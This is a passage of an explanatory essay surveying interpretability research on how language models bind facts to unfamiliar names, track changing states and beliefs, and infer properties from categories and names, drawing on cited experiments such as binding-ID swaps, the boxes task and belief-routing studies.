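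People also have more than one attribute. Ilse has a trade and a town, so the tag "first" is not enough to determine which one a question is about. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) finds that models use a rough grid in their activations, with one index for the entity and another for the relation. Ilse's town and trade would then be two cells with the same entity index.

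### Three routes to an answer

Two, three or seven pairs make a short text. A guest list or a set of patient records might contain dozens of new names, and order of mention turns out to be a poor guide to the middle of a long list. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied texts with up to 20 groups and found that models combine three mechanisms for retrieving an answer:

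- The positional mechanism works out that the question concerns, say, the fourth group, and retrieves the answer from the fourth group.
- The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question. Asked what Tim loves, it looks for the item bound to "Tim".
- The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer that leads directly to the answer's own token.

In ordinary text all three give the same answer, so the researchers had to build texts in which they give different answers. One text reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea," and the question is what Tim loves. The answer is tea. Another reads "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea," and the question is what Ann loves. The answer is pie.

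The researchers ran the model on the text about Ann's pie and saved the activations at the last token of the question, just before the model retrieves an answer. They then inserted these activations into the run about Tim's tea. What the model says next depends on what the activations contain:

- If they contain "second group", the answer is jam, because Joe's jam is second in the text about Tim.
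- If they contain "Ann", the answer is ale, because Ann loves ale in that text.
- If they contain a pointer to "pie", the answer is pie.

If the activations play no part in retrieval, the model still says tea.

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer when the inserted activations pointed to the beginning or end of the list. When they pointed to the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the small model Gemma-2-2b-it. Many of the remaining answers came from groups near the one it pointed to, so the mechanism indicated position only roughly. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were much more precise, each favouring a single group.

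A model needs both the lexical and the reflexive mechanism because it processes text from left to right. In "Tim loves tea", the activations at "Tim" cannot record what Tim loves, because "tea" comes later. The activations at "tea" can record that it belongs to Tim, so the lexical mechanism can answer "What does Tim love?" It cannot answer "Who loves tea?", because the answer is "Tim" and the activations there contain nothing about tea. For that question, the model uses the reflexive mechanism, which relies on a pointer to "Tim" copied into the activations at "tea". The word "tea" in the question retrieves the pointer, which leads back to "Tim". This fits the finding that the reflexive mechanism mattered most when the answer came first in its group, and the lexical mechanism when it came last. "Where does Tomas keep bees?" should therefore rely more on the lexical mechanism, and "Who keeps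 bees in Porto?" more on the reflexive one.

The researchers tested whether the inserted activations carried a pointer to "pie" or the word "pie" itself, already chosen as the answer. They changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", a word that appears nowhere in the text about Tim. Inserting the activations did not make the model say "cod", which suggests that it had received a pointer with nothing to point to. When they repeated the experiment one layer later, after retrieval, the model did say "cod".

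Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the three mechanisms in one formula. The score of group i is

Y_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve centred on i_P. Its width σ and the weights for the lexical and reflexive mechanisms vary with the place in the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. After fitting the formula to interventions on Gemma-2-2b-it, the researchers compared its predicted probabilities with the model's own, on a scale where 1 means identical. The formula scored about 0.95. A version with only an exact positional mechanism scored 0.44, which is lower than the 0.50 scored by giving every group the same probability.

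The pattern appeared on two tasks in nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion weights. The researchers also ran ten tasks on two of the smaller models and got similar results. Varying the wording of each sentence made no real difference.

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) looked for the features that make Llama 3.1-8B attend to one box label and not another. They found that order usually takes up two or three dimensions, and the identity of the item in question usually takes up nine or ten. Changing either set of dimensions moved some of the attention to a different box, and changing both moved most of it.

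### When many new names share a text

The formula suggests how a model would confuse one person with another. Suppose a question is about the tenth person on a list, and the positional mechanism gives that person a score of 2.0 and each neighbour 1.8 (invented numbers). If those three were the only candidates, the usual conversion from scores to probabilities would give the right person 38% and each neighbour 31%. If the lexical mechanism then adds 4 to the right person's score, the probability rises to 97%. Without that lexical signal, the model is close to guessing among the three.

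Mix-ups should therefore be more common in the middle of a list than at its ends, and the wrong answer should usually be a real attribute of someone mentioned nearby rather than an invented one. These errors are hard to catch because a reader who searches the source for the wrong answer, such as "Porto", will find it.

Binding should be less reliable in longer texts. As Gur-Arieh and colleagues added more filler, such as "this is a known fact", between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the model had almost no positional information about the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest this may help explain why language models often miss facts in the middle of long documents.

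These predictions are plausible, but they come from experiments in which researchers forced the mechanisms to disagree. When the researchers made the positional mechanism agree with the lexical or the reflexive one, the model consistently gave the answer both mechanisms supported. The experiments do not show how often the sharp signals fail in ordinary use, or whether natural mistakes involve neighbouring entities. Something similar does happen with images. Huang and colleagues describe a test in which a vision-language model, asked to report what was in one square of a grid, combined shapes from that square and the one next to it. Such errors became much rarer when the researchers supplied the squares as separate images.

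A model may also bind facts to the right people and still keep those people poorly separated internally. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) examined texts that gave two entities different colours. At the token for one entity, a simple classifier could read off the other entity's colours almost as well as the right ones. The small advantage for the right colours disappeared within about 16 sentences of filler. The paper concludes that models go back to the original sentence when a question requires it, rather than keeping a cleanly separated record for each entity.

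*Slot Machines* (2026) finds that a single token carries information about more than one entity, most reliably the current one and the one before it. The models it tested could make only limited use of the information about the previous entity. Newer frontier models can do a task that these models failed, so they may have better ways of comparing two entities.

Some mix-ups happen even though the model has the right information. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes cases in which a model gave the wrong attribute while a probe, a small classifier trained on its activations, could recover the correct one. In these cases the model fails to use the information, so better storage would not help, though rephrasing the question might.

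Recent models make few mistakes in simple cases. Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, gave Qwen models long lists of statements like "James lives in Tokyo" and asked where one person lived. The Qwen3-VL models were right about 98% of the time even with 400 people on the list. Accuracy was lower when the question took two steps, such as asking where the person who likes oranges lives. Mix-ups should therefore be rare with a handful of new names in a short message. They are more likely in long documents and when a question requires identifying one person or fact to find another.

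### How models learn to bind

Nobody programs binding into a language model, so training must produce it. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small models from scratch to find out what kind of training binding requires. Each example had the form "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall", but with arbitrary tokens in place of the words. The pairings changed in every example, so memorising them didn't help.

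To see whether the models had developed binding IDs, the researchers swapped the tags and counted how often the answer flipped. It flipped 23% of the time with a vocabulary of five tokens and nearly always with every larger vocabulary. The flip rate was 100% when any token could be either an entity or an attribute, but fell to 44% when every token had a single fixed role during training.

The design of the network mattered much less. A plain network without attention also reached 100%. Li and Webb conclude that diverse data causes binding IDs to emerge. Ordinary text has a diverse vocabulary, and the same first name appears with many different facts. But "Porto" is nearly always a place and "Tomas" nearly always a person, which is closer to the condition with fixed roles. Experiments on small models can't show how these opposing influences combine in a large one.

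A model can give good answers without having such a mechanism. In a related task, where models had to continue a pattern of tokens, some reached 95% accuracy with a flip rate of only 5% by using a statistical shortcut. After much more training on the same data, the flip rate rose sharply. A model could therefore pass a test on familiar kinds of names with a method that fails on unfamiliar ones. When Li and Webb reversed the roles that tokens had played in training, models trained on a small vocabulary with fixed roles failed, while those trained on a large vocabulary succeeded.

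*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) compares ten versions of a full-sized model, OLMo-2-7B, saved at points from 5 billion tokens of training to the finished model. Early in training, the model's activations for a question were organised by the person named in it. They then became organised by the order in which the text had mentioned people, some time before the model could make much use of that order to find the answer. The layers involved kept shifting until late in training.

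Training on images appears to change which mechanism a model relies on. Buzeta and colleagues trained a small model on texts that described up to eight coloured shapes and gave each shape a label, then asked for the label of one shape, such as the red one. The model learned this perfectly but averaged only 37.2% accuracy on texts with more than eight shapes. The researchers continued its training with images of the shapes and later mixed text back in, still with no more than eight shapes. Accuracy on the longer texts rose to 69.5%.

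The researchers used the method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues and found that the original model relied almost entirely on position, while after training on images it relied mainly on content, which they call the symbolic mechanism and which is the same as the lexical one. Their explanation is that a red circle can be anywhere in a picture, so the model can't find it by looking for "the second item". In a text of at most eight items, counting is an easy shortcut, but it fails when the list is longer than any the model has seen.

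Images also take up many tokens, so the benefit might have come just from practice with longer inputs. To test this, the researchers padded the text with meaningless tokens, which raised the text-only model to 57.5%. Longer inputs explain only part of the improvement. Combining padding with images gave 83.6%. The exact method the models learned varied with the image encoder and even with the random starting weights.

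Released models show a smaller shift in the same direction. Buzeta and colleagues compared three generations of Qwen language models with their vision-language versions. In each pair, the version trained on images relied more on content relative to position. The ratio rose from 1.82 to 2.46 in Qwen 3, and by about 0.1 or less in the two older generations. The versions may also differ in other parts of their training, so the small controlled models are better evidence that images cause the change.

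### Names made of unfamiliar pieces

Most of this research used invented people with names like Alice, Ann and John, which any model has seen millions of times. Feng and Steinhardt used only single-token names, and Dai and colleagues drew theirs from a pool of 523 such names, so the researchers knew exactly which activations to replace. A name like "Varnholt" is split into several tokens that mean little by themselves, so a model has to combine them before it can attach facts to the name.

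There are good reasons to expect binding to work for unfamiliar names anyway. Ferrando and colleagues found that early layers gather a name into its last token, which suggests how a model could treat several pieces as one entity. Binding IDs also seem to be independent of what they are attached to. Feng and Steinhardt erased the IDs from a text about three people and three countries and replaced them with IDs estimated from a task about people and fruits. Accuracy was 0.80, against about 0.31 with random vectors. IDs from a task about coloured shapes gave 0.71. If an ID works for both shapes and people, it should also work for an unfamiliar surname. The order dimensions that Lee and colleagues identified also worked for items that had not been used to find the dimensions, although those items were ordinary words.

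Behavioural results also suggest that models bind facts to names. Niu and colleagues recorded perfect scores on invented words when the facts were in the context, which would be hard to achieve without binding. These scores do not show which mechanism the models used.

Longer expressions are also harder to study. In one of Feng and Steinhardt's tasks, the attributes were one-sentence biographies. Exchanging people between texts worked as expected, but exchanging biographies did not, because the researchers replaced only the first token of each biography and the remaining tokens still carried the original information. An experiment on a four-token name could fail in the same way even if the model had bound the name correctly.

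Models will probably have the most trouble with new names that resemble each other. The positional mechanism uses only the order in which names are mentioned, so unusual spelling should not affect it much. But the lexical mechanism has to match the name in the question to one name in the text, and "Varnholt" and "Varnholm" may share most of their tokens. If the match is ambiguous, the model has to fall back on order, which is least reliable in the middle of a long list. Long lists of similar drug names, product codes or members of one family would have both problems. To test this directly, researchers could give a model two lists of 20 invented names, one with shared tokens and one without. They could then compare how often the model confuses names in each list, and whether it confuses them with neighbouring names or similarly spelled ones.

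## Tracking which facts hold, and according to whom

Besides linking each fact to the right person, a model needs to track whether the fact still holds and who stated it. If a text says that Ilse Varnholt works in Tromsø and later that she has moved to Bergen, both towns are linked to the right person, but only Bergen is still correct. Researchers call keeping up with such changes entity tracking. If the text says that Tomas Beckrell told a neighbour that Ilse has retired, it establishes only that Tomas said so.

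### The boxes task

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, devised what became the usual test of entity tracking. Each text lists the contents of seven boxes and then gives up to 12 operations that put objects in, take them out or move them. The model has to complete a sentence about what one box contains. Here is a version with three boxes:

| Step | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
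|---|---|---|---|
| Start | lamp | spoon | map |
| Move the spoon from Box 2 to Box 1 | lamp, spoon | empty | map |
| Put the bell into Box 2 | lamp, spoon | bell | map |
| Remove the lamp from Box 1 | spoon | bell | map |
| Move the bell from Box 2 to Box 1 | spoon, bell | empty | map |

A test has to score changed and unchanged boxes separately, because a model that ignored every operation would be wrong about Box 1 but still right about Box 3. In 2021, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas trained a classifier on a model's activations, and it identified about 75% of the states in a similar task. But Kim and Schuster found that 87.6% of the cases were easy, because the container either hadn't changed or ended up empty. On the rest, the classifier was right 3.1% of the time.

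On the boxes task, GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated each box's starting contents. One version of GPT-3.5 tracked changes and was still right more than 25% of the time after seven operations on the same box. The GPT-3.5 models had trained on a lot of computer code, and Kim and Schuster suggested that this helped because programs often change the values of variables. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) extended the comparison to open models.

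### A running record or a search when asked

CodeLlama-13B evidently works out the contents of only the box named in the question, rather than keeping a list of what is in every box and updating it after each sentence. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for such a list in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* by training probes on the activations at the last token before the answer. Probes for whether an object was in the named box were right nearly 90% of the time, where chance was 50%. Probes for which box held each object were right less than 30% of the time for objects the text had mentioned, where chance was about 12%.

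Tang and colleagues conclude that models gather the relevant facts in parallel once the question is clear. The model didn't seem to work through the operations one by one. If it had, the box's earlier contents should have been easiest to read in earlier layers, and they weren't.

Probes of this kind can miss information that a model stores in another form, so experiments that change the activations are a useful check. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used texts in which Box R holds a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and an instruction then swaps the contents of R and S. A model could rewrite both boxes as soon as it reads the swap. Alternatively, it could keep the original tags (0 for R and the rabbit, 1 for S and the sock) and apply the swap when asked, using a rule that converts one tag into another:

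ρ(0) = 1, ρ(1) = 0, ρ(2) = 2

Asked about Box R, the model would start from tag 0, convert it to 1 and retrieve the object with tag 1, the sock.

The evidence favours the second method. Information about the sock travelled from its first mention to the answer without passing through an updated Box R. Replacing the activations at the end of the swap sentence affected only the box in the question, while replacing those just before the answer had a larger effect on all three boxes. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) were enough to answer correctly 89% of the time. The full model scored 100%, and random sets of 38 heads scored 34%. Oh and Demberg found similar circuits in three other models, although the Llama models stored the tags somewhat differently. The main experiments used a single swap and boxes named by letters. Adding more boxes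 and an irrelevant swap didn't change the pattern.

Both papers studied models that answer immediately. A model that reasons in writing can note the contents after each step and refer back to those notes in its context.

The way models handle removals is less reliable. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama marks a removed object with something like "removed", and that this mark, wherever the object was, makes the model less likely to name it. Erasing the mark at the object's token brought the object back into the answer, while erasing the corresponding information at the box's token did nothing. In the original task each object exists only once, so a mark that ignores the box gives the right answer. The researchers wrote new texts where it shouldn't, and counted how often the models wrongly left the object out:

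| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes an object from a box that never held it | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object, and one loses it | 56% | 27% |
| An object leaves one box and later goes into another | 62% | 1% |

A weak model might make a similar error with people. If Tomas and his cousin both sell honey and the cousin stops, the model might leave honey out of its description of Tomas. None of these studies tested this. The larger model made fewer errors in all three situations.

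### When an old fact wins

If models reconstruct the current state when asked, they can mistake any outdated fact in the context for the current one. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, use the term "stale binding" for errors in which the model gives an earlier value of the same variable. They repeatedly reassigned one variable in a text and asked Qwen2.5-7B for its latest value. Of 333 wrong answers, 331 were earlier values of that variable. Texts of the same length without reassignments caused almost no errors, so length alone doesn't explain the problem.

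*What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) reports the same pattern in Jev, a model that chooses an answer in a single pass. Jev found every individual update when asked about it, but its accuracy fell to 53–80% when the answer depended on 16 updates. Of 145 wrong answers, 134 gave an earlier state of the right user and only 3 confused one user with another, which indicates that Jev bound states to the right users but failed to track which state was current.

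The right value is usually still there. When Qwen and Llama models gave an old value, a probe on their final activations assigned the current one an average probability of over 80%. Guo and colleagues trace the errors to attention, which tends to favour old values. They explain how this can happen with a simplified model in which the chance of copying a value equals its share of attention. If the current value has attention score s and each of n old values has score u, the current value's share is

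exp(s) / (exp(s) + n · exp(u))

Suppose, for illustration, that a model is twice as likely to give the current value as any one old value. It would be right 67% of the time with one old value but 33% of the time with four, even though the current value is still its most likely answer.

Mentioning an outdated fact can lead a model to repeat it, even when the text says the fact no longer holds. In one comparison, the text said that a preference was no longer current, and moving that reminder closer to the question raised Qwen's rate of outdated answers from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o gave no outdated answers in either condition. A correction such as "Ilse no longer works in Tromsø" could therefore backfire in a small model, and naming the new town last is presumably safer.

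Stronger models stay accurate through far more updates. After 256 revisions of one variable, GPT-4o gave an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. Guo and colleagues then built logs of 2,048 operations that shuffled items among 16 slots. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, and a length limit cut off another 9 of its responses. Both models answered all 40 correctly when given the final contents of the slots.

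These failures may have a different cause. After so many shuffles, nearly every item has probably been in nearly every slot, so almost any wrong answer would count as an old value. In one case the researchers checked, Opus correctly traced an item backwards through 210 moves and then misread one. This looks like a slip in a long calculation, which few texts about a new person or product require.

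### Models and people on short stories

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, used short stories about someone tidying a room, which are a more natural test of reading than moving objects between numbered boxes. In a typical story, a woman puts a key in a basket, notices a photo there, moves the key to a box and the photo to a bag, and then looks out of the window. The stories had five levels of complexity, from one object in one place to four objects in four places.

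The researchers recruited 48 people for the first four levels and gave them up to 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. They excluded from each task anyone who scored below 50% on it. Accuracy fell from 87.2% at the simplest level to 65.0% at the fourth when people wrote the location themselves, and from 89.0% to 76.0% when they chose between options. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference.

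The researchers treated a model as choosing whichever continuation it gave the higher probability, the one in which the woman picks up the key from the right place or the one with the wrong place. Accuracy in the Pythia family rose from 53.5% at 70 million weights to 89.6% at 12 billion, and reached the overall human accuracy of 79.3% at 410 million. Kim and Schuster had found no tracking in text-trained models hundreds of times larger, so the boxes task probably measures skill at following procedures as well as tracking. Because Pythia's training data includes some code, these results can't show whether code is necessary for tracking.

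Small models did worse when they had to produce the answer. Instruction-tuned OLMo 2 models scored 55.3% with 1 billion weights, 65.6% with 13 billion, and 93.5% with 32 billion. People scored 75.3%, but they didn't attempt the hardest level, which the models' averages include. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with about 70 billion weights each, were close to perfect at every level.

People were also under time pressure, while a model can attend to any sentence of the story at any time. Kim and Schuster say they had no trouble with the boxes when they could reread the text. The comparison shows that models handle ordinary stories well, but not that they understand them better than a reader who can look back at the text.

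This study also comes closest to testing new names. In one version, the objects had pronounceable non-words as names, such as "pothlard" and "gallel". Accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of its level with ordinary objects, although the models assigned far lower probabilities to the texts with non-words.

### Who believes what

Suppose Tomas has moved from Porto to Braga, but Ilse hasn't heard. A model asked where Tomas lives should answer Braga, and a model asked where Ilse would send him a letter should answer Porto. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied how models keep track of what each character knows. In one of their stories, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee. They worked out how Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers a question such as what Carla believes her cup contains:

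1. In layers 20–34, the activations at "Carla" and "cup" record that these are the second person and the second object.
2. In layers 33–38, the activations at "coffee" contain copies of both markers, which serve as an address. Next to them is a marker for coffee itself, "second drink".
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so copies of their markers reach the last token. Attention matches them to the address at "coffee" and brings back "second drink".
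4. In layers 34–52, the last token therefore carries "second drink", without the word "coffee".
5. Between layers 52 and 56, attention uses "second drink" to find the word "coffee" and copies it to the last token.

Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 5 lookbacks. The method suits a system that reads from left to right, because the model processes the story before it reaches the question. It can store addresses next to the facts, then use them to retrieve whichever facts are needed to answer the question.

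To test step 4, the researchers used a second story with the order reversed and new drinks. Its answer was tea, the first drink. When they replaced the first story's last-token activations with the second story's at layers 34–52, the model answered "beer". This was wrong for both stories, but beer was the first drink in the first story, so the activations must have carried the answer's position. After layer 56, the same replacement produced "tea" in all 80 cases.

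A story can also state that Bob sees what Carla does. Without that sentence, the model answers that Bob's belief about Carla's cup is unknown. With it, the activations at that sentence hold a marker for who sees whom, and a third lookback, between layers 24 and 31, uses the marker to let the model draw on Carla's information when answering about Bob. Stories with two characters weren't enough to establish exactly what this lookback retrieves. The characters are also either informed or ignorant, never mistaken, so the model never has to keep a false belief separate from a conflicting fact.

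Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, tested conflicts between belief and reality with texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found two components in the activations of models with 7 to 14 billion weights. A "slot" holds the colour. Changing it altered answers about reality nearly as strongly as answers about Anna's belief, so it does little to separate the two. A "router", found in the activations at the question, determines whether the model answers with the believed colour or the real one.

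To show that the router carries no colour, the researchers copied it from a text about a belief involving a different object and colour into a question that the model would otherwise have answered with the real colour. Every time, the model switched to the believed colour from its own text rather than the colour from the other text. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2-7B reduced accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero. When a question specified neither belief nor reality, the models usually answered with the real colour.

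### One switch for many contexts

*One mechanism for many mental spaces*, by the same three researchers, examines whether models use this arrangement for other statements that hold only in a limited context. It covers nine kinds of context, including paintings, dreams, hypotheticals, the past and reported speech. When a text gave a cup one colour in reality and another in a painting, probes could recover both colours at a later mention of the cup.

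The researchers trained an intervention to control one kind of context and applied it unchanged to others. They scored the result as

(effect on other kinds − effect of a random intervention) / (effect on the same kind − effect of a random intervention)

A score of 1 means the intervention works as well on other kinds as on its own, and 0 means it does no better than chance. The scores were 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B, so the models apparently use much the same switch for beliefs, hypotheticals and the past. Reported speech matters most for trust, but the evidence for it is weaker because it comes only from probes and correct answers. The transfer experiment covered only hypotheticals, possibilities, the past, beliefs and paintings.

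Contexts can also be nested, as in "Alice used to believe the cup was blue". For her past belief, the models reused the component that holds the colour but used a separate router, and changing one router did not affect questions that relied on the other. They did much worse with "might". Given that someone might believe the cup is blue and does believe it is red, they often answered red when asked about either the possible belief or the actual one. Larger models handled most of the other combinations almost perfectly.

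### Reporting a claim without adopting it

If a leaflet says that Varnholt organs never need tuning, a model that can distinguish "the leaflet says X" from "X" can answer a question about the leaflet and still leave open whether the claim is true. Four-year-olds in Sabbagh and Shafman's experiment did something similar when they remembered an ignorant speaker's label only as something the speaker had said. A model that couldn't make this distinction would have to treat every sentence about an unfamiliar name as fact or ignore them all.

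The experiments used cups, boxes and common first names, but they are still relevant to invented entities, because no model has stored the colour of Anna's cup and so the cup is as new to it as Ilse is. In the experiments on mental spaces, a direction in the activations that separated reality from fiction for one object also did so for other objects and for people. There is little reason to think it would fail for someone called Varnholt. The direct evidence is thin, though, because the stories with non-words tested only where things were, and the studies of belief included no unfamiliar names.

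A more serious gap is that the texts about belief and reality always supplied both answers. When asked about the world, the model could ignore Anna's belief because the next sentence gave the cup's real colour. With a new product, the leaflet may be the only source. If someone asks whether Varnholt organs need tuning, the context then contains only one candidate answer and the weights contain none. The model would have to say that the claim comes only from the leaflet. These experiments show that models can separate a claim from a fact in set tasks that contain both, but not whether they would do so for an invented entity with a single source.

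Ordinary documents also give weaker cues than the test sentences, which put "Anna believes" or "in reality" right next to each colour. A leaflet names its publisher once and then makes its claims without repeating the source. A model has to keep track of that source over many pages, and the results on short templates don't show how well it does this.

A model may attribute a claim correctly in its answer and still reason as though the claim were true. In another experiment on mental spaces, Qwen2.5-3B read an object's colour and a rule for who should receive objects of that colour. One intervention always changed the colour the model reported but never the recipient it chose. Another always changed the recipient and changed the reported colour 32% of the time. The two were less separate in Falcon3-3B, where changing the reported colour also changed the recipient about half the time. Still,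 a model might correctly write "according to the leaflet" and then recommend the organ as though the claim were true, so a test of trust should cover the recommendation as well as the wording.

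## Generalising beyond what was said

A model that links the right facts to Ilse Varnholt, and tracks which of them still hold, can repeat the text accurately, but people usually also want it to infer things the text doesn't state. Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?*, give the example of a new television show. Anyone who hears that something is a TV show can conclude that people watch it and don't eat it, even if no description mentions this.

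A generalisation is warranted if the stated facts, combined with general knowledge, make it very likely. It is an overgeneralisation if the claim is firmer than the evidence supports. Tromsø lies north of the Arctic Circle, so a model given the fact that Ilse works there can safely conclude that she sees dark winters. Adding that she skis would be an overgeneralisation, because plenty of people in Tromsø don't, but "She may well ski" would be fine. Too much caution is also a failure, because a model that didn't place Tomas Beckrell in Portugal when the text mentioned only Porto would be of little use.

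### Where wrong conclusions come from

Suppose a model reads the sentences about Ilse and Tomas and then writes a short profile of Ilse. It describes her as a German-born woman who skis at weekends and has honey on her bread. None of these details are in the text, and they have different origins.

The skiing comes from the category of people who live in Tromsø. The German birth and the gender come from her name. The honey probably comes from the sentence about Tomas's bees, which has no bearing on Ilse.

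Changing one detail at a time would test these explanations. If the output no longer mentions skiing when Ilse works in Seville, the skiing came from the town. If the output describes her as Finnish when her name is Aino Korhonen, her nationality came from the name. If the output no longer mentions honey when the sentence about Tomas is removed, the honey came from that sentence. The town and the name are at least weak evidence about Ilse, so a model could use them and hedge. The bees are no evidence about her, so the model should ignore them.

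### Inheriting properties from a category

Misra and colleagues built a test of whether models can apply a category's properties to a new member. A text introduces two invented animals, a "wug", which is a kind of beaver, and a "dax", which is a kind of gorilla. The researchers check whether the model assigns a higher probability to "has a flat tail" after "wug" or after "dax". Beavers have flat tails, so the correct answer is "wug". In *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024) gave this test to 12 models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights. Without solved examples, the models generally scored around 50%, the same as guessing. With up to six examples about other animals and other invented words, their scores rose to about the level they reached on the same facts about real animals.

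The researchers then reworded the task as the question "Which one of them has a flat tail?" They had also planted a shortcut by making the right answer always the animal mentioned first in one set of examples and always the one mentioned last in another. Several models, including Llama-2-7b and OLMo-7B, did well on test items that followed the pattern and much worse on items that broke it, at times worse than chance. They had learned the position of the answer instead of its meaning. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B stayed above chance.

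Four models further trained to follow instructions also scored above chance in both versions. But one of them, OLMo-7B-Instruct, still favoured the first animal after being given examples in which the second was always right.

This test requires binding as well as inheritance, because a model that has stored the fact about beavers must still work out which invented animal is the beaver. The models are also small and old by current standards, so their scores are weak evidence about today's best systems. The results still show that a model can appear to reason about a new thing while relying on word order, so a test needs items in which word order gives the wrong answer.

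Models can also generalise along categories that nobody has named. People who hear that robins have a certain kind of bone expect it in sparrows more than in whales, which psychologists call property induction. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) looked for it in Pythia and OLMo 2 models by mixing sentences about eight invented entities into their ordinary training text. The entities formed a family tree in which close relatives shared more properties, but the sentences never described the tree.

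One entity, "bisder", also had a property that its closest relative, "ruper", never had in the training text: it "chubbles bragely". The researchers measured how far this property spread to ruper, compared with control properties C₁, C₂ and so on that belonged to more distant entities:

induction advantage = log p(P | ruper) − average of log p(Cᵢ | ruper)

Here P is bisder's property and p is the probability the model assigns to a property after the entity's name. A positive number means that the model transferred more to ruper from its close relative than from distant ones. The models showed this advantage, but it vanished when the researchers removed the shared properties, so the models must have used those properties to group the entities.

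Larger models showed a smaller advantage when trained on the same amount of data. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large model memorises each fact separately before it needs to find what the facts have in common. The larger Pythia models did memorise faster, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. The experiment repeated the facts in every batch of text for 5,000 training steps, and its tree was tiny and much more orderly than facts about real products.

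The prompt could also override the categories learned in training. When it repeated sentences implying a different grouping enough times, the models extended the property according to the new grouping. This would help a user whose categories are more up to date than the model's, but a misleading description can also lead the model to make wrong inferences where it would otherwise have been right.

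### What a name gives away

A model may answer "Sweden" when asked where Astrid Lindgren was born because it has stored the fact, or because the name sounds Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, separated the two possibilities by inventing people with a name generator, so that no model could have stored facts about them. GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models still often completed prompts about these people confidently. An answer counted as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five rewordings of the prompt. After filtering, more than 8,000 such cases remained for each model.

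Some of these answers followed from the name, and others from the wording of the prompt. For example, a model might say that "Adam Doe" was born in London just because "was born in" and "London" often occur together. So a consistent answer doesn't show that a model has any facts about a person. Saynova and colleagues also re-examined 1,209 correct answers by GPT-2 XL that earlier research had treated as recalled facts, and judged that 510 of them probably relied on such shortcuts.

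Names carry information about nationality. In *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, Inoshita (2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini only a name and asked it to choose among 99 nationalities. It was right about 76% of the time, compared with 48% for the best conventional classifier, and its wrong answers tended to be countries in the right region. If some of the names belonged to well-known people, the model may have recalled their nationality, so its accuracy on unfamiliar people could be lower. Even at 76% accuracy, a model that states a nationality for every unfamiliar name will be wrong about one time in four.

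Models also infer gender from the sound of a name. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023), an early version of ChatGPT continued sentences about invented people such as "Pelcra" and "Pelcrad". It used feminine pronouns for 71% of the names ending in a vowel and 25% of those ending in a consonant. People make similar guesses, because women's names in English end in vowels more often than men's do.

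The evidence is weaker for invented words that aren't personal names. People do find meaning in such words. For example, Edward Sapir found in 1929 that people thought a "mal" was bigger than a "mil" (recounted in *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?*, 2025). In *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), Chen, Loca and colleagues gave five models a real Italian word and asked which of two invented words was closer to it in meaning. The models agreed with individual Italian speakers 48.5–58.8% of the time, and only one result was reliably better than the 50% expected by chance. FastText, an older program that builds a word's meaning from its letter sequences, agreed with the speakers 66.3% of the time.

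FastText had an advantage because the researchers had used it to choose the words. The speakers also disagreed with one another so much that no system could have matched them much more than 70% of the time, but the models fell well short of that limit. They did better at matching an invented word to one of two real words, with a best score of 59.7%.

One possible explanation is the way software splits words into tokens. GPT-4o receives "mesetta" as "mes" and "etta", which preserves a real Italian ending that means "small". It receives "silargloipe" as "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", none of which suggests a meaning. Models can be better at inventing words than at interpreting them. In *Iconicity in Large Language Models* (2025), people could partly understand words that a model had coined to sound like their meanings. A model will probably infer more from a new person's name, or from a compound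 of real words like "levamisole dermatitis", than from a brand name made of arbitrary syllables.

### Leakage from nearby text

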